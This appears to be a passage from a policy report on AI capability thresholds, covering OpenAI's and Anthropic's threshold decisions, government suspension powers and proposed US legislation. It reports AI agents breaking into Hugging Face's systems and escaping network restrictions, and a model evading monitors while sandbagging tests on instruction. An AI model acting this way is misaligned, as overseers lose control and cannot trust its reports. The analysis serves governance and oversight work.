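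In both cases OpenAI added safeguards and launched the product. In Google DeepMind's clearest case, also from 2025, no safeguard had to be ready at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it, so the company planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The company also learned that it needed to watch the next model. The UK pension regulator's triggers were supposed to work in much the same way.

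### GPT-6 Astra

The precaution was much more disruptive in August 2026. After testing Astra, an unreleased model, for several days, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

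For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI was therefore working out what the highest level required while it had a model that might already have reached it.

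On 18 August, some of OpenAI's training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, while many other workloads were still on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This seems compatible with the wording of the rule, under which the company must specify safeguards but need not finish them everywhere. OpenAI also hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical. Still, a reader of the 2025 framework could easily have expected a complete stop.

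The precaution was still expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If monitoring raised an alert about a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks, partly in response to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it's hard to say how much would have stopped because of the threshold alone.

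On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test Astra found and used two zero-days, flaws that were not previously known. Working with experts, OpenAI then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

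The definition requires zero-days in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described in detail attacks on only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence that it didn't publish. On the published evidence, it could have argued for the weaker label but chose the stricter one.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical. It judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the limits on the model's most advanced abilities. When users in tests tried to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other protections, such as filters and restrictions on risky accounts, for the remaining 8.5%.

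OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reports that Astra could escape the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to do badly in a test without being noticed. Because this evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions, it doesn't show how often Astra would evade monitoring unprompted. When a model hides its abilities, OpenAI's framework already requires the company to find a way round the problem or use a cautious upper estimate. But if a model can do badly unnoticed, a low score is weaker evidence that it is below a threshold. Capabilities become harder to rule out, so a company that strictly followed the "cannot rule out" rule would apply it more often.

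By late October, a Critical rating was no longer exceptional. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another Critical model, with Astra's protections, to developers and all paying ChatGPT subscribers on its main plans, at half the price of the model it replaced. OpenAI gave reading invoices as an example of a suitable job for it. Reusing protections makes sense if they work, and OpenAI expects in its framework that most releases will need few new ones. But this also means that crossing the threshold again prompts little new action. Critical is OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, so a more dangerous model would have no further threshold to cross.

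OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It was still planning the update in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version in late October. By November the company had at least added new procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use, and another when it moves to release. These reviews happen whether or not anyone has decided that the model has crossed a capability threshold, which avoids part of the problem.

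### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its own policy before OpenAI faced its hardest case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the original 2023 policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge.

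Anthropic gave up the pledge mainly because of competition. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others with weaker safeguards continued, those others would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

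According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a copy of the company's announcement, the policy had rested on "if-then" commitments, under which a model that crossed a capability threshold had to get the corresponding safeguards. In practice, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models were passing the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a pass didn't show that the risk was high. The company had enough doubt to act on its own but lacked the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to do the same.

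The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At CB-2, for example, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of biological request and to advise policymakers on detecting threats. For the industry, it recommends a standard that it does not promise to meet alone: a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security good enough to withstand most state hackers.

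Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. In any other situation, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

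In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also noted that the new policy is designed above all for flexibility. Anthropic's argument about competitors doesn't address the complaint about trust. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and people who relied on it could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had foreseen competition in 2023.

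As substitutes, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and issues regular risk reports. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals, including the launch of ambitious research projects on security. The goals and reports give outsiders more information than the earlier policy did, but missing a goal doesn't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

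The old pledge itself created some of the pressure on it. If a company must pause whenever it doubts whether a model has crossed a threshold, its managers have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not. They can admit doubt more easily when it only leads to an examination. Dropping the pledge might therefore have made Anthropic more willing to report that a model had crossed a threshold.

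### Doubt about new biological weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that two of its models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of replacing rare experts. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. In that model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic placed it past CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled that model out.

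Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold in May 2025 and treated it as though it had, but when it was unsure about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it treated that model as though it hadn't. It may have been less uncertain the second time, since it did reach a conclusion about Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's current policy requires it only to say whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold, whereas the 2024 version required it to show that the model was far enough below it.

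A finding that Opus 5.5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold would probably have changed less for the public than it sounds. Anthropic gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as its other recent general-release models, and expanded safeguards are most of what it plans to do at CB-2. The finding would have mattered more for the arguments Anthropic could make to policymakers and for pressure to improve its security.

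Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows how much these decisions still depend on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2, and thezvi agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Unless that number is agreed beforehand, a model could cross the threshold through a series of modest improvements, none of which stands out.

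### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

The automated-research threshold matters most for Anthropic's remaining commitments, and the company has found it the hardest to define. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI.

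Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to 60% of its old pace and that AI raises it to 120%. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is only a fifth faster than it used to be, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue instead of running away. This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it is less suitable for detecting dependence on AI, because a laboratory could hand most of its research to its models and stay below the threshold.

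In its August risk report, the company concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold. In September, it said that its measures for Opus 5.5 showed no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that the model was far from being able to replace its researchers. Whether an acceleration is sustained and whether it is attributable to AI are both open to doubt, because a speed-up has to last before anyone can call it sustained, and someone has to estimate how much of it is due to AI.

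METR had been examining the same question inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had last revised only a week before 15 July. METR estimated that the speed-up by October was 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval includes values both above and below the threshold.

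Anthropic gave two official answers over the next few days. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The system card is about one model, while the statement to investors is based on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects.

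Thezvi thought the system card was far too confident given METR's findings. He also noted that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of one of Anthropic's internal models and that METR had estimated the speed-up from a later internal model. A judgement about a released model can therefore miss acceleration from a stronger model used only inside the company. The determination for investors, however, covered the whole company. The risk of being sued for misleading investors in a prospectus may also have affected Anthropic's decision, though the company hasn't said so.

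At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes his announcement, adds that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. The threshold may not have been the reason for either step. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

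The policy almost certainly didn't require the delay. Amodei wrote that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed clear evidence that no competitor was close. The delay shows that a company can slow down voluntarily after its research threshold is met, but not that crossing the threshold makes it slow down.

### Precaution, or lines that moved?

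One reading of this record is that the thresholds worked. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex before anyone had proved that these models were dangerous. OpenAI kept to the same approach with Astra, even though it disrupted work for weeks. Waiting for proof would have delayed action in each case and left people less protected from possible harm in the meantime.

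The other reading is that companies redrew the lines as their models approached them. Anthropic's own record of changes gives this some support.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Reaching a threshold for AI that can copy itself and adapt now prompted further tests, where it had previously required stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | Comprehensive tests became due every six months instead of every three |
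| March 2025 | The company dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The unconditional pledge to pause ended |
| May 2026 | The company revised the CB-2 threshold |
| April and July 2026 | The company revised the automated-research threshold |

Not all of these changes reduced the demands on Anthropic. It says it revised CB-2 to match the threat more closely, but doesn't say whether the new version is easier or harder to reach. The self-copying threshold went from a rule with a fixed response to a trigger for closer examination, which may be the better use of an uncertain test. Anthropic also added thresholds, including the first one for AI research in October 2024. People learn what a threshold should measure mainly when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections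 and convenient ones would tend to happen at the same time, and the record of changes can't show which is which.

The burden of responding explains the pattern better than either reading alone. In 2025 both companies had safeguards ready and would have gained little by giving a model the benefit of the doubt, so they treated uncertain cases as if the threshold had been crossed. Under Anthropic's old pledge, doubt at the higher levels would have required a far more burdensome response, and the company dropped the pledge before it was tested. Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI accepted a large burden based on a judgment of "cannot rule out". But the worst disruption lasted weeks, and an attack by the company's own agents had just shown what might happen. The pattern rests on only a handful of decisions by two companies, so it could easily change.

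### What outsiders could check

In each of these cases, the company ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and chose the response. Anthropic's board can even approve changes to the company's thresholds itself, once the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have proposed them and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been consulted.

Outside evaluators have had more influence than this suggests. Anthropic reported in September that METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with its own view of the model's research ability. METR then disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold, after 11 weeks inside the company in which it saw internal test scores and interviewed staff. The second assessment addressed a somewhat different question, the pace of the whole company's progress, which METR could answer only because it had seen data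 on unreleased models.

Readers can't follow all of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and what kinds were missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. If he is right, publishing them would increase the danger that METR was investigating. A government supervisor with access to the same evidence could check it without publishing it.

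The policy also does not guarantee outside review when it would be most useful. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company has concluded is past the research threshold. While Anthropic believes that none of its models has crossed, nobody has to check that belief, though the trust can ask for a review and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report. METR reviewed the August report because Anthropic invited it to. Even the November determination may not make the next review compulsory, because Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it.

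## What should follow when a trigger is tripped, and where does a fixed target do better?

METR could dispute Anthropic's judgement that its models had not crossed the research threshold, but it couldn't make the company act on its findings. A government supervisor can have that power. It could ask the developer for information, order an outside test, require stronger safeguards or suspend the model. These steps shouldn't all require the same evidence, because an unnecessary request for information takes a developer a few days to answer, while an unnecessary suspension could cost it much of its revenue.

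### How much evidence each step needs

The earlier rule for deciding when to examine a model works for the other steps too. Officials should act when the probability that the model is dangerous is above F / (F + M), where F is now the loss from taking that step against a harmless model and M is still the loss from leaving a dangerous one alone. In this invented example, M is 100.

| Step | F | Probability needed | Deadline | Who decides | Appeal |
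| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | 0.5 | 0.5% | Developer replies within days | Supervisory staff | To a senior official |
| Outside test | 5 | 4.8% | A few weeks, with an end date | Head of the supervisory team | To a senior official, on scope and secrecy |
| Required safeguards | 25 | 20% | A date stated in the order | Head of the agency, with written reasons | To a tribunal |
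| Suspension | 100 | 50% | Immediate, but lapses unless renewed | A minister or a judge | To a court, within days |

The last three columns show one reasonable arrangement and don't describe any country's law. The figure for information requests assumes that officials use what they learn, since asking for information doesn't prevent harm by itself.

A short suspension needs less evidence than a long one. If stopping a harmless model for two weeks causes a loss of 10 instead of 100, the probability of danger needed to justify stopping it falls from 50% to 9%. Officials could therefore issue a brief emergency order on limited evidence and use the time to find out whether a longer one is justified.

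Deadlines for officials also need a default that applies when they are missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would make developers submit models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the centre having enough staff to test models on time. If a missed deadline held the model back instead, understaffing would hurt developers and give them a reason to lobby for a bigger testing budget.

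### Why leave the choice to supervisors?

A legislature could write all these steps into law and leave officials no discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for discretion, but only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, the aim matters more than the dangers of discretion, and supervision can achieve the aim. It concludes that all three conditions hold for frontier AI developers.

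Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Crossing the threshold would bring a company under supervision but would not determine what officials do next. They would start with regular reports and could then ask about a particular system or sit in on internal meetings. A company that was open with them could expect lighter treatment.

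The main argument for discretion is that the right response depends on details that a legislature can't foresee. Suppose two models reach the same biology threshold. One has millions of users, so filters on dangerous requests matter most. Only the developer's researchers use the other, and the main worry is that somebody steals it. A rule that required filters for both would do little to prevent theft.

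The objections to discretion are serious, though. The pay gap already gives officials a reason to defer to the industry, and someone who wants to stay in the field has few other places to work because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Discretion can also lead to inconsistent decisions. One developer might be delayed for a month over a test result that another explains away in a phone call. Written reasons would make such differences easier to spot, but a developer can't compare its case with a competitor's if the reasons are secret.

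Officials who can choose when to act may delay, as American bank supervisors did for years. Wills argues that supervisors often use their power effectively despite limited accountability, but the banking record suggests that they are better at noticing problems than at making firms fix them. The rules therefore probably need to allow officials less flexibility over whether to make a decision when a trigger is tripped than over what to decide.

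Expertise may be the hardest problem. If five developers each release a significant model every two months, the supervisor has 30 models to test in a year. At three weeks per model, that is 90 weeks of work, enough for about two full-time teams. In a month when all five release a model, it would need about four. Hiring may also get harder as testing becomes more difficult. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons for acting harder to understand. An agency that can't test the models fails the third of Wills's own conditions.

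### Two models offline for nearly three weeks

On 12 June 2026, the US government went straight to the most severe step, issuing Anthropic a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

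Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It apparently consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could find them too.

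This account comes from a company that wanted access to its product restored. Officials may have had better evidence than they shared, but they never gave their own account. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June without explaining them. Anthropic restored access the next day.

Speed was the one clear strength of this approach. If the jailbreak had let people attack power stations, a month of hearings would have been too slow, and the directive showed that existing law can take a model offline within hours. But an emergency justifies skipping the hearing only at the start, and the controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's statement mentions no written finding that the company could respond to and no condition it could meet to end the suspension.

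The standard was also a problem. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak were enough for a suspension, almost any new model could be suspended, and officials could choose which developers to punish. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

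### What Europe and Illinois can require

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more gradual set of powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help.

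Under the Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

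This is close to the ladder in the table, with two gaps. First, the Commission gives the developer a deadline for answering a request, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide what to do with the answer. Second, the Act may not cover an accident in a developer's own test environment. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that it generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market.

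Illinois will require audits on a fixed schedule rather than when a trigger is tripped. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance with its frontier AI safeguards, beginning in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Because every covered developer is audited, none can avoid an audit by lowering a test score. But a yearly audit is slow when models change every few months, and it checks whether a developer met the requirements, not whether the requirements were enough.

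### Two proposals for Congress

Two American proposals would set a procedure for suspending a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes it, based on a Politico report.

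| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm that justifies suspension | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Almost the same |
| Outside reviewers | Commerce licenses them, and they must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours | Commerce registers them, and they must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
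| Who suspends the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| When a court gets involved | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before the suspension |

In both cases the harm must come from particular causes, such as a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability, so one Secretary could reasonably act at a probability of 1% while another waits for 50%.

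The FRONTIER Act sets more precise time limits, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Suppose a reviewer concludes on 1 March that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The reviewer must refer the case by 4 March. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that day, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem if there was time. The order would lapse on 18 April. A final order issued on 18 April would need a written finding and would lapse on 17 July unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

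Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, which was missing in June. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The reviewer has 72 hours to raise the alarm, but the summary gives the Secretary no deadline for responding, so a Secretary who preferred to do nothing could delay indefinitely.

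Anthropic's draft guards better against a hasty or political suspension, because a judge has to agree first. It also makes it easier for officials not to act, since they have to decide to go to court and then win. Judges would depend heavily on expert witnesses, many of whom probably work for the industry. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

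The outside reviewers are a weak point in both proposals. Under Anthropic's draft, laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A reviewer might still be lenient with a client to keep its business. To discourage this, the FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to revoke a reviewer's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The reviewer keeps its licence if it reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored, so it has a good reason to report problems in writing.

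Only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the previous three years, would need a licensed reviewer. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had only $3 billion in revenue would fall into the next tier down. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that an auditor in that tier would check whether the developer complied with its own framework, and that nobody would have to judge whether the framework was adequate. The Secretary could still suspend the laboratory's models, but would be less likely to hear about a danger in time. The bill would let officials raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made small developers more dangerous.

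As introduced, the FRONTIER Act also gives officials little power between a review and a suspension. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such powers, an official who finds poor safeguards must choose between a recommendation and something close to a shutdown, and will usually choose the recommendation. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would fill most of this gap by letting officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

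None of this is law. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan's revised text was still unpublished at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

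Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could push for a tougher bill, but President Trump can veto it, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

Congress would also have to decide which agency is in charge. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also require developers to maintain the ability to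 slow down, suspend or shut down their models. This requirement is sensible whoever gives the order, because an order to suspend a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out.

### When an incident is the trigger

The Kill Switch Act was partly a response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face shortly before Congress received these bills. OpenAI also responded, by pausing one kind of training for two weeks, as described earlier. It paused training again after 20 September, when an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

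Both accounts describe a company that stopped work because of something its models had done, without waiting for a test score. Incidents are useful triggers because they show what a model does without being told to, and whether the company's network controls and monitoring work. Capability tests mostly measure whether a model can do something when told to. A test of hacking skill could show that a model can break into another company, but not that it would try or that nobody would stop it.

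Incidents also reveal rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs. Testers who run it 1,000 times have a 90% chance of never seeing it. A developer that runs the model a million times a day would expect 100 such events daily, and at least a few should be noticed.

A trigger based on incidents is tripped only after harm has occurred. If one incident in 20 is serious, there is a 5% chance that the first one is serious and about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten is. The number of recorded incidents also depends on detection, so a developer with poor monitoring can look safer than a careful one. Some dangers give no warning. A model that can help design a biological weapon may cause no incident until somebody uses the weapon.

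Supervisors could reduce the harm from waiting by counting near misses. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. The threshold for reporting is far lower than the one for suspension. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable, but a suspension would have required evidence that something much worse was about to happen. OpenAI therefore paused voluntarily when the government might not have been able to order it to.

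One weakness of voluntary pauses is that the company that pauses also decides when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It may have been right to resume when it did, but a supervisor could have asked to see the evidence first, or at least required OpenAI to publish its conditions for resuming beforehand.

### Targets for risk

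Under the approaches described so far, someone must still judge how dangerous a model is after the trigger is tripped. A fixed target would settle part of that judgement beforehand. The most direct kind is a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

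Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 0.02% a year. A model that made each group 1.5 times as likely to succeed would raise that chance by 0.01 percentage points, which is exactly the limit.

| Groups that try each year | Yearly risk without AI | Largest improvement the limit allows |
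| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.005% | 3-fold |
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.5-fold |
| 80 | 0.08% | 1.13-fold |

Nobody knows the number of groups, and it makes a large difference. The effect of the model is just as uncertain. The laboratory trial with novices gave an interval of 0.74-fold to 2.62-fold. That range includes the limit of 1.5, so the trial couldn't have shown whether the models met it, even if novices' work perfectly predicted terrorists' success.

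Koessler and colleagues still see good reasons to state such a limit. A company has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it knows how much money the model could bring in, which makes it harder to justify a higher figure to itself later. A stated limit also makes it more likely that somebody will act on the risk estimate. For a supervisor, this is the main attraction of any target, because if a developer has plainly missed it, an official who does nothing has to explain why.

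A target also gives a developer more certainty than a supervisor's judgement does. The developer knows what to aim for, and an official can't raise the standard just because he distrusts the company. The developer can also look for the cheapest way to meet the target, which it couldn't do if a rule required a particular filter.

But a target gives developers a reason to lower their risk estimates, which is easy to do. A developer could assume 5 groups instead of 20, which would double the improvement the model is allowed to provide. If the developer also chose a lower baseline for each group, the allowed improvement could be several times larger. Nobody could prove these assumptions wrong. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive to produce low estimates among the main arguments against risk thresholds. They would therefore use such thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them,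 at least until the estimates improve.

The FRONTIER Act contains a target that would be even harder to measure. Very large developers would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits would pass if it had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage (an expected loss of $10 billion), but fail if it had a 10% chance (an expected loss of $100 billion). No current test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities. The rule would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

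### Targets for safeguards

A safety case is a less numerical kind of target. The developer has to present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer without giving it a single score to aim at. But if the argument depends on four independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%.

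Somebody also has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. This decision has the same problems as other discretionary ones, because a reviewer who is overworked or hopes for a job at the company can accept a weak case. Safety cases work best as a target if the reviewer has to publish reasons for accepting them.

Security standards are easier to check. A supervisor could require a developer's systems to withstand a determined criminal group, then hire professional hackers to test this by trying to steal the model. If the developer doesn't know when or how they will attack, it can't improve the result much without improving its security. The requirement is also useful when a model's abilities are in doubt, because the developer can strengthen its security without measuring those abilities exactly.

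The stricter versions are less certain. A hired team's failure to get in doesn't prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail. A company that writes its own standard can also narrow it, as Anthropic did in May 2025 for threats from insiders. A public authority should therefore set the standard, even if it borrows heavily from what companies have learned.

Fixed targets do better when they apply to something the developer controls and outsiders can test, such as theft protection, incident reports and a working way to shut a model down. These measures are a small burden compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and they are worth having whatever a capability test shows. Developers near the frontier could be required to meet basic versions of them even if no trigger has been tripped. Fixed targets work less well for dangerous capability, because limiting it requires measuring it, which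 tests do badly.

### A trigger followed by a target

Triggers and targets can work together. A capability trigger identifies the models that need more protection, and a target specifies how much. Koessler and colleagues would start from a risk threshold, trace the ways a model could lead to harm, and then choose the capability thresholds and safeguards that should keep the risk below its threshold. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

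In the invented biology example with 20 groups a year, a model that doubles each group's chance of success adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, twice the limit. If safeguards kept four out of five groups from getting any help from the model, the added risk would be 0.004 points, well within the limit. A supervisor could set the capability trigger at a 1.5-fold improvement and, once a model trips it, require safeguards that keep at least four in five groups from getting any help.

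With this design, officials don't have to ban a model just because it is capable. They can also reach a decision about its safeguards without knowing exactly how capable it is. OpenAI and Anthropic followed roughly this pattern when they added safeguards in doubtful cases, although they set both the trigger and the target themselves.

A target that applies only after a trigger is tripped does not cover a model that hides an ability during the test or gains it later from added tools. This is another reason to apply basic security requirements to every frontier developer.

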